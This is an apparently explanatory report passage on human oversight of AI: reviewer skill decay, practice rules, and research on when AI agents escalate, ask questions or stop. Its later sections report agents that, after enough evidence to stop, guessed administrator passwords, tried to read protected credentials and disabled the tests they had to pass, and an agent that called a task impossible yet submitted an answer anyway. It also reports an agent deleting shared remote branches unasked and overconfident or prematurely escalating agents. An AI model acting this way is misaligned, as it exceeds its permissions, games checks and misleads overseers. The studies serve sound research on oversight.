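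### Can hard cases make experts better?

Working through a queue of difficult cases might improve an expert's skills instead of eroding them. Bainbridge pointed out that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience controlling the process and thinking about it. Operators of the most successful automation, which rarely needs them to intervene, may therefore need the most training.

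Fraud investigators, for example, could benefit from reviewing a queue of alerts. In setting A, an investigator who opens 1,000 alerts sees 150 frauds and learns the answer to each case. Opening 1,000 random payments would turn up two frauds. The queue therefore provides 75 times as much practice at recognising fraud, and investigators very likely learn something from it.

Reviewers may learn only a narrow skill, however. They practise distinguishing fraud from legitimate payments that resemble it, but if the model failed, they would have to pick fraud out of all payments.

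None of the studies above followed experts who moved from a normal stream of cases to a flagged one. The closest evidence comes from medical training. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review that found simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Trainees in these simulations work on selected cases and get feedback. A fraud queue also provides both, but a moderation queue usually lacks feedback.

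### How novices learn when the easy cases are gone

New fraud investigators used to learn on the easy alerts while making decisions that were useful to the bank. If an AI agent closes those alerts, new investigators start with the cases it could not settle. Rinta-Kahila expects the same difficulty in other professions and fears that the next generation of programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well without hands-on experience.

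*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how well programmers learn something new with an AI assistant. The participants were 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who knew Python but not the library used in the study. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with the library, and a randomly chosen half had an assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

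The engineers who had the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The assistant saved only about two minutes on average, which could be due to chance. The engineers without it made more errors, and Anthropic, which ran the study, suggests they learned from fixing them.

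How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four engineers left all the coding to it and averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven asked it only conceptual questions and averaged 65%. The groups were tiny, and because engineers chose how to use the assistant, those who asked conceptual questions may have been keener to learn from the start. The quiz came straight after the task, so it measured what people had picked up in half an hour and provides no evidence that experienced programmers forget what they already know.

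The average effect differs across other trials. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mainly asked for explanations. In other trials totaling 1,222 participants, assistance made people worse at working alone afterwards, especially if they had asked for solutions instead of hints.

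A supervisor could easily miss a loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, and their results with AI overestimated how well they later did alone. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for the rest, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

Results for novice doctors are more encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who learned colonoscopy with an AI tool later did better examinations than trainees taught conventionally. However, the study looked back at the work of only six doctors, and trainees in colonoscopy still see the easy patients.

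Where automation has taken over the easy cases, a bank could train new investigators on past cases. They would judge each payment without seeing the model's score, then learn the outcome. The bank can include ordinary payments, and also frauds that the model released and cardholders later disputed. Neither kind appears in the live queue. But the training would no longer pay for itself, because 40 past cases a day at $5 each would cost $200 per trainee without settling any new payments.

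### Why a better checker can leave a weaker backup

Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, built a mathematical model of how much skill an organisation will pay to maintain. Its staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. The model uses sensitivity, from signal detection theory, and assumes that evidence from different sources adds up:

sensitivity² = *B* + *K* + *C*

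Here *B* is the evidence that people without special training would have, *K* is the staff's skill, and *C* is the evidence from the checker. Each further unit of evidence helps less once detection is high. Suppose *B* is 0.25, *K* is 0.48 and staff wrongly flag 5% of harmless cases. One more unit of skill then raises the share of errors detected from 53% to 64% with a weak checker (*C* = 2.25), but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with a strong one (*C* = 16).

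Practice costs money because people do routine work more slowly than the machine. An organisation that weighs this cost against the expected harm will therefore pay for less practice as the checker improves. In the model, it does so even though it foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from missed errors itself. The table gives the simulated results after the checker has worked without a break for a long time.

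| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model whose parameters Gan and Gan chose, not from measurements of a real organisation. They show that a better checker can leave a much weaker backup, but not how often this happens or how large the drop would be.

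Choosing the strong checker may still be reasonable. Over a long run that includes failures, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. During failures, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. The better choice depends on whether an error made during a failure would be much worse than usual. In the model, keeping enough skill to detect at least half of all errors at any time would raise the costs of the organisation with the strong checker by about 15%.

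Retraining that starts after a failure begins comes too late for the first decisions. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, an organisation that needs one unit of skill throughout must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 units. A quicker response is to flag more cases. If the organisation with the strong checker accepted false alarms on 20% of harmless cases instead of 5%, it would detect 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5%.

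The argument holds only if the checker and the staff can largely replace each other. If only an expert could interpret the checker's output, a better checker might make skill more valuable. Gan and Gan also assume that people notice when the checker fails. If the checker stops detecting a new kind of fraud without warning, staff may keep relying on it.

### Practice required by law

Some regulators require regular practice instead of leaving it to the employer. To keep an active licence, an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. Before flying, an American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the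 same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

Take-offs and landings are easy to count, but the count does not measure the thinking that gave Casner's pilots the most trouble. Other practice is harder to track. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency was not well positioned to determine how often they did.

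The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates human oversight but sets no minimum amount of practice for the people who do it. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could manage without it.

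The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so organisations need to check which date now applies to them. The list excludes software that detects financial fraud, so the duties would not normally cover a card company's investigators.

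Professional bodies can set more detailed standards than a general law. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, which covers how doctors should acquire and maintain competence with AI tools. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of doctors' performance with and without it.

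Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules to people who check automated work. Reviewers would have to do a minimum amount of checking without the machine and take regular tests on cases with known answers. Those who fell below the minimum would return under supervision. The tests would have to be large, because even 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases could fail to reveal a gradual decline in one person's performance for some time.

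### How much skill is worth keeping?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current AI agents wear down the abilities people need to supervise them. They want developers and employers to treat reviewers' attention and skill as seriously as the agent's capabilities. Their proposals include regular work without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. They also warn of a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve more, companies treat those approvals as signs of success, and training then favours agents whose plans are easy to approve.

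Their slogan overstates the evidence. The Polish doctors and the software engineers used AI to help with a task, and neither study measured people whose job was to approve an agent's work. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential risk and do not show it happening.

They also answer several objections. One is that people may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but reviewers need skill and attention to use them, and no display makes up for an exhausting shift. Another objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such reliability and that current safety rules still depend on human oversight.

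A harder objection is that human skill may not be the best backup. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the automated check caught far more than the testers did. People would have to improve enormously with practice before they could replace that check, and a second, independent check might protect users better for less money. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has another good checker, can safely delay decisions or can suspend the service.

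Practice on real cases can also harm the people those cases concern. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in 31.9% of patients before they had the tool and in 39.5% with it. If they practised without the tool on 100 patients, they might find polyps in seven or eight fewer people. Simulators and recorded examinations avoid this risk, though they may not reproduce the full range of patients.

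Van de Sande and colleagues compare the change to the arrival of calculators and autopilots, and argue that moving skill from one task to another is harmful only if an institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the machine is absent or wrong. Those skills depend on the job. If a card company's fraud model fails, the company can hold large payments for an afternoon while engineers repair the model, so its investigators may not need the skill to search the whole stream of payments by hand. A pilot has to be able to take over from a failed autopilot at once, because the plane cannot stop in mid-flight.

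## Can AI systems be trained to know when to escalate?

Even skilled reviewers can help only with the cases that reach them. A language model that chooses those cases needs two separate abilities. It has to estimate its own chance of being right, and it has to weigh that chance against the harm an error would do and the time a person would spend on the case. The second ability has proved much easier to teach. A model can fail to escalate when it should because it mistakes an 80% chance of being right for 99%, or because it estimates the 80% correctly but ignores that a mistake would wipe a database.

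### Measuring a threshold that nobody set

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the two abilities separately in eight language models from four families. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then made a prediction. In the second turn, it saw its own prediction and chose either to act on it or to escalate. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint and plotted how often each model escalated at each level. They fitted a straight line to the results and defined each model's implicit threshold as the accuracy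 at which it would escalate half the time.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if the hint implied certainty. Model size does not explain the differences, because the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the reverse was true of the GPT-5 models.

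The best threshold depends on costs that weren't in the prompts, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get far fewer escalations, even with the same instructions.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint. If a model escalated as often without a hint as it did when the hint implied 90% accuracy, they inferred that it was behaving as if it expected to be right 90% of the time. The inferred estimates exceeded the model's real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its real accuracy of 78% only because its errors cancelled out. It underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated by as much as 27 on comments. The method would misjudge a model that responds differently to a stated accuracy than to its own doubts,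 so the 66% is a better measure of how the models behaved than of what they could have reported about themselves.

### Teaching the cost rule

The researchers next told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the best threshold. They also varied how much the models reasoned before deciding. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

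| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen gained almost nothing from either change alone. With more reasoning, it made better predictions but escalated less. The reasoning runs covered only 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so differences of a few points mean little.

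Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, worked much better. Qwen's training examples showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of one escalation. At 80% accuracy and a ratio of four, acting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 escalations, which is less than the cost of escalating, so the model should act. After training, Qwen chose correctly in at least 98% of cases in every test. The tests covered cost ratios from 2 to 50 and included the film ratings, which the researchers had left out of the training data.

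But the hint included the model's likely accuracy. Without it, the model's score fell to about 84% in tests on hotel bookings and loans. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an invented accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 50, any guess in that range leads to escalation, which is nearly always right. At a ratio of four, the decision depends on the guess, and the model scored only 48% to 68%.

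The training therefore taught the model to apply the cost rule but not to estimate its own accuracy. A company that already has a reliable accuracy estimate for each case could apply the rule with one line of ordinary code, so estimating accuracy is the skill that most needs training.

### Learning to predict failure

Agents can badly overestimate their chance of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate that chance before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than those made afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Agents were best calibrated when asked to look for bugs in their work.

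Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward for each statement was

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Honest estimates earn the most under this rule. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time in some situation, it earns 0.79 on average by stating 0.7, but only 0.75 by stating 0.5 and 0.70 by claiming certainty.

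In simulated household tasks, training with a confidence reward reduced the average gap between the agent's confidence and its success rate from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. In recorded runs of an online shopping task, steps from successful runs were compared with steps from failed runs. Confidence was higher at the step from the successful run in 86% of comparisons, up from 50% before training. Training without the confidence reward raised that figure only to 56%.

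In two of three environments, a formula that used only the number of steps taken and the length of the output predicted success at least as well as the agent's trained confidence. The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its confidence is therefore more useful for deciding whether to take on a task than for noticing halfway through that the work has gone wrong.

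Another approach rewards the choice between answering and escalating directly. Suppose a right answer earns one point, escalating earns none and a wrong answer loses *λ* points. A model with a chance *q* of being right then does better by answering only when

*q* > *λ* / (1 + *λ*)

Training with a penalty of 3 for errors fixes the model's confidence threshold at 0.75, and a penalty of 19 fixes it at 0.95. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that if the cost of an error changes, a company would generally have to retrain the model or choose a different one. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model trained this way learns only whether its confidence is above the threshold, and it may stop attempting hard questions and so stop improving at them. A company that instead trains the model to estimate its confidence can move the threshold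 whenever its costs change.

### Handing over halfway through

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats escalation during a task as an optimal stopping problem, one of choosing when to stop collecting evidence and act. A small junior model starts the work and, after each step, either continues or hands over to a stronger senior model. The junior model updates its estimated chance of success as evidence comes in, such as its uncertainty about the next word. Suppose the chance starts at 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the latest signal is twice as common in failed attempts as in successful ones, the odds halve to 0.75 to 1, and the chance falls to 43%.

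At the last step, the best threshold for handing a case to the senior model is calculated as it would be for a fallible reviewer. In Shaikh's simulation, the senior was right 90% of the time and the penalty for a handover was 15% of the penalty for an error, so the junior model did best to hand over when its confidence was below 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. Earlier in the task, the junior can also wait, since one more step adds only a small penalty and may settle the question.

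A simple rule that ignored this option handed over 68% of tasks, most of them after a single step, and got 93.4% right. Shaikh calculated the best rule by working backwards from the last step. It handed over a task only when the estimate fell below a threshold, which was 2% to 8% until the end, when it rose to 75%. This rule handed over 40% of tasks, got 96.0% right and used less computing.

The simulation was built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so it confirms the mathematics but provides no evidence about real models. It does illustrate the main danger, which is that confident errors can reduce escalation when more of it would help. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing attempts look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37%.

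Shaikh also ran one test on real models, using 257 short programming tasks. The junior model solved 62.3% alone and the senior 80.9%. When the junior handed over as soon as its estimate fell below 50%, the pair solved 74.7% and generated about as many tokens (pieces of text) as the junior working alone. A system that let the junior finish before deciding whether to hand over needed 41% more tokens than the junior alone to reach 75%. Each token from the larger senior model costs more, so token counts understate the cost of handing over.

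This test used a constant threshold, so the more elaborate rule for when to wait remains untested on real models. Shaikh also did not test handing over to a person. This would be worthwhile less often because the person would need time to understand half-finished work.

### When the reviewer's accuracy changes

A system can also be wrong about how accurate the reviewer is. Methods for learning to defer normally treat a person's accuracy on a given case as fixed, but people get tired, and some improve as they settle into a task. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) lets the deferral rule change over time. One version learns a separate rule for each position in a work session. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next and also receives a record of whether the expert's recent decisions were right.

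Mou and colleagues tested the method on photographs, using simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators. Standard learning to defer got 90.4% to 93.9% of the images right, depending on the annotator, and the recurrent version got 93.7% to 94.8%. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest could be due to chance. The method also improved results on chest X-rays and hate speech, but those experts were entirely simulated, and the researchers had exaggerated the X-ray expert's fatigue to make differences between methods visible.

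Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of a session. Withholding all feedback on the annotators' recent decisions reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when an expert departed from the usual pattern, because the system had no other way to detect the change.

But the system gets this feedback only on the cases it defers. Suppose a moderator does badly late in the morning, and the system responds by deciding nearly everything itself. If the moderator recovers after lunch, the system will receive hardly any new decisions that could reveal the improvement. Mou and colleagues note this problem and suggest deferring occasionally to gather feedback. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, build this into their method, which sometimes chooses at random between answering itself and deferring to one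 of the available experts. This sends some cases to a worse decision-maker, but it helps the system find out who has improved.

Both methods also need feedback on whether the expert was right, which a moderation platform often cannot provide. In the experiments by Mou and colleagues, the simulated experts' accuracy depended only on time, so the results do not show whether the method would work with a reviewer whose errors change because the queue has become unbalanced.

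### Asking for missing information

An agent may be unsure because the problem is hard or because nobody has told it what the user wants. A stronger model could solve a harder problem, but often only the user can supply a missing requirement. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice such gaps. They took 300 programming and database tasks and altered each one so that three to five facts were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining quick. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, which answered only questions aimed at one of the gaps.

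The best models of early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing. The GPT models asked only one or two questions per task, although the average task was missing nearly four pieces of information. Claude Opus 4.6 asked more questions, but it sometimes wrote that a task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway.

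The researchers also scored the agent's questions by combining the share of gaps it asked about with the share of its questions that were useful. An agent that found four of five gaps by asking 50 questions would score only 14.5%.

Newer models do far better. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored about 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 77% and GPT-6 Astra 65%, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 10% for GPT-5.4. The score appears to be the share of tasks solved within three attempts, but the older models' figures differ from those in the paper, so leaderboard scores should not be compared with the paper's. The benchmark includes only tasks that models could rarely solve without asking questions, so much of the rise probably comes from better questions. But 200 of the tasks are public, and some models may have trained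 on them. The score also does not measure how many unnecessary questions an agent asked.

The software around a model also affects whether it asks for help. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, ran commercial coding agents on these tasks and found that some products' built-in instructions discouraged questions once the agent had begun to write code. With new instructions that insisted on asking, OpenAI's Codex solved 53% of tasks, up from 7%, and asked an average of 4.7 questions, up from 0.5. Similar changes raised Claude Code's success rate only from 3% to 15%. An agent that seldom asks may therefore be able to ask well but have been discouraged from asking by its instructions.

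Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training favours those that earn the most reward, can also teach a model to ask. In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 120 tasks at a time. Each useful question added 0.3 points to the reward, each irrelevant or repeated one subtracted 0.1, and the model received up to one more point for the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and also solved more tasks, although the reward did not depend on solving them. A model trained only on database tasks also improved at asking about software, and one trained only on software tasks improved at asking about databases, which suggests that the models had learned something general about when to ask.

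This reward favours asking questions. In a task with four gaps, finding one earns 0.3 points plus a quarter of a point, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of being useful. A busy user might want to be asked only when that chance is much higher. *Asking What Matters* (2026) puts more weight on the user's time. Its trained model matched GPT-5 on underspecified software tasks while asking 3.0 questions on average instead of 5.1.

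Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, studied questions about financial tables, some of them ambiguous, such as a request for an amount without the year. A model fine-tuned on example conversations that included clarifying questions never asked one in the tests. After reinforcement learning, it asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous requests and 26.0% of the clear ones.

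That is a large improvement, but most requests are clear. If 160 of 1,000 requests are ambiguous, as in the study's data, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of them and on about 218 of the clear ones. Around 60% of its questions would be unnecessary. Users who learned to expect needless questions might start answering without much thought, as they do with permission prompts.

### Rewards that discourage stopping

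Training that rewards only finished tasks gives an agent no reason to stop. With no penalty for a wrong answer, *λ* and the threshold are both zero, so an agent with a 1% chance of success scores better by continuing than by escalating. Penalizing escalation also lowers the threshold. If a wrong answer loses three points and escalating loses 0.2, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.70. This penalty is reasonable if it reflects the value of the user's time, but setting it too high teaches the agent to guess.

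Rewarding a model for finishing a task can encourage it to ask questions if somebody answers them and the answers help. But in many training tasks the instructions are complete and nobody is there to answer, so a question only wastes a step. Li and colleagues found that even with a simulated user present, the model asked about far fewer ambiguous requests when they removed a bonus for asking at the right time. A model that never asks during training can't learn that asking would have increased its reward. *SpeakRL* (2025) avoids this problem by rewarding the quality of the questions instead of task success, and its trained model still had an 80% higher success rate than the original model.

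The clearest evidence of agents that fail to stop comes from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*. They gave eight models software bugs to fix and broke the working environment in various ways, for example by making the source code read-only. For each fault, they defined the evidence that should convince an agent it needed outside help, such as a refused edit followed by a refused attempt to change the file's permissions.

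In 98.6% of runs where only outside help could fix the fault, agents found enough evidence to stop, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and a third of the runs reached the 80-step limit. Some agents guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected credentials or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every unsafe request the researchers detected in these runs came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

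Adding a tool for escalating to a person, with instructions on when to use it, made a large difference.

| Runs that needed outside help | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Unsafe request after sufficient evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the persistence to training for completion. That is plausible, but they did not compare models trained with different rewards. The agents could already end a run and report their work as unverified, so the improvement may have come as much from the instructions, which presented escalation as an acceptable result, as from the tool.

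The tool also caused some agents to give up too early. In ten runs, an agent escalated without having fixed anything, even though the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of those runs came from one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

Another model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, rarely used the tool. For this model, the researchers added a simple program that detected telltale sequences of errors and then reminded the agent to consider what it could still do. With the reminders, the agent escalated in 42.5% of the runs that needed help, up from 16.3%. When an escalation led to a repaired environment, the agent could continue, and the share of bugs it fixed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. On tasks without a fault, its success rate hardly changed.

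## What should an escalation tell the person who receives it?

An agent can stop at exactly the right moment and still show the user nothing but a line of code to approve. The costs that determine the escalation threshold can also put a price on a better message. Let *L*₀ be the expected loss when the reviewer decides from a bare flag, and *L_m* the expected loss when the reviewer also has the message. The value of the message is

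*V* = *L*₀ − *L_m* − *r*

where *r* is the cost of the extra time it takes to read. An escalation is informative if it improves the reviewer's decision, or later decisions, more than a bare flag would. A message that never changes a decision has no value for that decision, however accurate it is. If reviewers always weighed evidence correctly, extra information could never increase their expected loss, and a message could only waste their time. Real reviewers may give a misleading message too much weight, so *L_m* can be larger than *L*₀.

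### Two ways to ask about old branches

In an incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a software project. Local branches exist only on the user's computer, while remote branches are on a shared server where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the remote branches and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

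Suppose the agent stops before deleting anything and is 70% sure that the user wanted the remote branches deleted too. The figures here are invented. An unwanted deletion costs $400 in lost work and repairs. Wrongly keeping the remote branches costs $20, because someone has to come back and delete them.

One possible prompt shows only the delete command. Of the users who did not mean to delete the remote branches, 80% miss the problem and approve the command. A better prompt includes a question about whether the user meant to delete the remote branches as well as the local ones, and a warning that deleting them is hard to undo. With this prompt, only 5% of the users who did not mean to delete the remote branches approve by mistake. With either prompt, 5% of the users who wanted the deletion refuse it.

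| What the agent does | Loss from unwanted deletions | Loss from branches wrongly kept | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes without asking | $120 | $0 | $120 |
| Shows only the command | $96 | $0.70 | $96.70 |
| Asks about remote branches | $6 | $0.70 | $6.70 |
| Deletes only local branches | $0 | $14 | $14 |

The question lowers the expected loss by $90 compared with the bare command. If it takes 30 seconds longer to answer and the user's time costs $120 an hour, the extra time costs $1 and the net value is $89.

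Nearly all of this value depends on the assumed steep fall in mistaken approvals, from 80% to 5%. Hossain and colleagues measured a smaller fall, from 55% to 24%, with a fuller display. At those rates, the better message would still be worth about $36 before subtracting the cost of reading time.

An agent that deleted only the local branches and told the user so would lose $14 on average, far less than one that showed the bare command. A poor escalation can therefore be worse than a cautious default without escalation. Asking the question still beats that default, but by about $6 instead of $89.

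The better prompt omits the agent's 70% estimate because users already know what they meant. They may not know which branches the command would remove or who last worked on them, which the agent can look up. The model's estimate is more useful to a fraud investigator, who doesn't already know whether the payment is genuine.

Asking also causes less delay if the agent can keep working. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and that in Codex it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't respond, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. An agent that worked this way could delete the local branches immediately and leave the remote ones until the user replied.

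### Telling people that the machine deferred

The simplest addition to a flagged case is a notice that the model deferred the decision to a person. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested such notices on photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. A model filtered out photographs without animals and deferred those it could not classify with confidence. The researchers showed each of 198 online participants 80 deferred photographs and asked whether each contained an animal. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages, and did not know that the model had deferred all 80.

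| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% correct | about 56.5% correct |
| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% correct | about 59% correct |

The paper found that, on average, telling people about the deferral raised accuracy by about three percentage points, and showing them the prediction lowered it by more than two.

The predictions did harm through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an initial suggestion. When the model was wrong and people saw only its prediction, they were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. Compared with no message, the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points on photographs the model got wrong and raised it by 5.1 points on those it got right. Bondi and colleagues explain the imbalance by noting that people and the model tended to misjudge the same photographs. Where the model was right,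 most people already agreed with it, so there were fewer wrong answers to correct. People also followed the prediction more often when they were unsure.

The experiment probably overstates the harm, because the researchers chose photographs so that the model was right on exactly half, while it was right on 57.7% of all the test photographs it deferred. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would lower accuracy by less than one point at that rate, and would help if the model was right on more than about 63% of deferred cases. This is hard to achieve with an uncertainty rule, which defers the cases where predictions are least reliable.

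Bondi and colleagues suggest that people who knew about the deferral expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder. The clinicians studied by Jabbour and colleagues also rated cases as slightly more difficult when the tool deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 when they worked alone). Yet they missed more of the treatments that patients needed, so expecting a hard case does not guarantee a better decision. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise. Two Serengeti experts who took the same test also did better when they knew about the deferral, but otherwise responded somewhat differently from the volunteers.

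### Giving reasons instead of answers

A machine could avoid anchoring people on an answer by pointing out what to look at instead. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) called this learning to guide in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*. The machine supplies a short text about the features of the case that matter, and the person makes every decision. They objected that ordinary deferral leaves people without help on the cases that are usually hardest.

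In *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024) trained models that describe chest X-rays to write more useful guidance. They used a limited set of cases to train a second model to predict whether a text would lead to correct diagnoses. They then trained the first models to favour texts that the second model rated highly.

Most of the tests used a simulated doctor, but one lung specialist also judged 55 cases without knowing which version had written each text. The specialist identified 46% of the conditions that were present with the new guidance, compared with 36% with text from an ordinary version. With either version, about three-quarters of the conditions the specialist reported were wrong. One doctor is too few to establish the size of the benefit. The test also had no cases without text, so it does not show that guidance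 is better than no guidance.

*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024) describes a language model that looked for disorders in written reports on spinal scans and passed uncertain cases to a person. To guide that person, it gave its best reason for the diagnosis, its best reason against, a conclusion and a probability. In one example, the report described a compressed nerve without naming the disorder that would explain it, and the model estimated a 60% probability that the disorder was present.

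Twenty biomedical researchers, none of them spine specialists, judged the 30 reports that the model was least sure about. They first answered each one on their own. If they disagreed with the model, they read its guidance and could change their answer; otherwise they moved on. All 20 became more accurate. Whether they changed an answer depended on whether the model was right, which suggests that they did not simply defer to it.

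However, the guidance included a probability, so participants received an answer as well as reasons. A comparison group that saw only the model's answer would have shown how much the reasons added. The procedure also did not help when a participant and the model made the same mistake, and the Serengeti results suggest that such mistakes may be common.

In *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance*, Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2026) tried to limit anchoring by giving arguments on both sides. Their software first lists the conditions an X-ray might show, using a statistical method that caps the average share of true conditions left off the list. A model then writes two or three sentences for and against each condition, with instructions to state when it finds no supporting evidence.

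Two AI models stood in for doctors in the test. With the arguments, one found 59% of the conditions, up from 56% without them, and fewer of its positive findings were wrong. The other also made fewer false findings, but the share of conditions it found fell from 63% to 61%. The list included eight of the nine collapsed lungs, and both models rejected all eight. The researchers had set a loose cap of 45% on the share of true conditions the list could miss, and it missed about 43% in an average X-ray. The models could not restore these, just as reviewers cannot correct a released case they never see.

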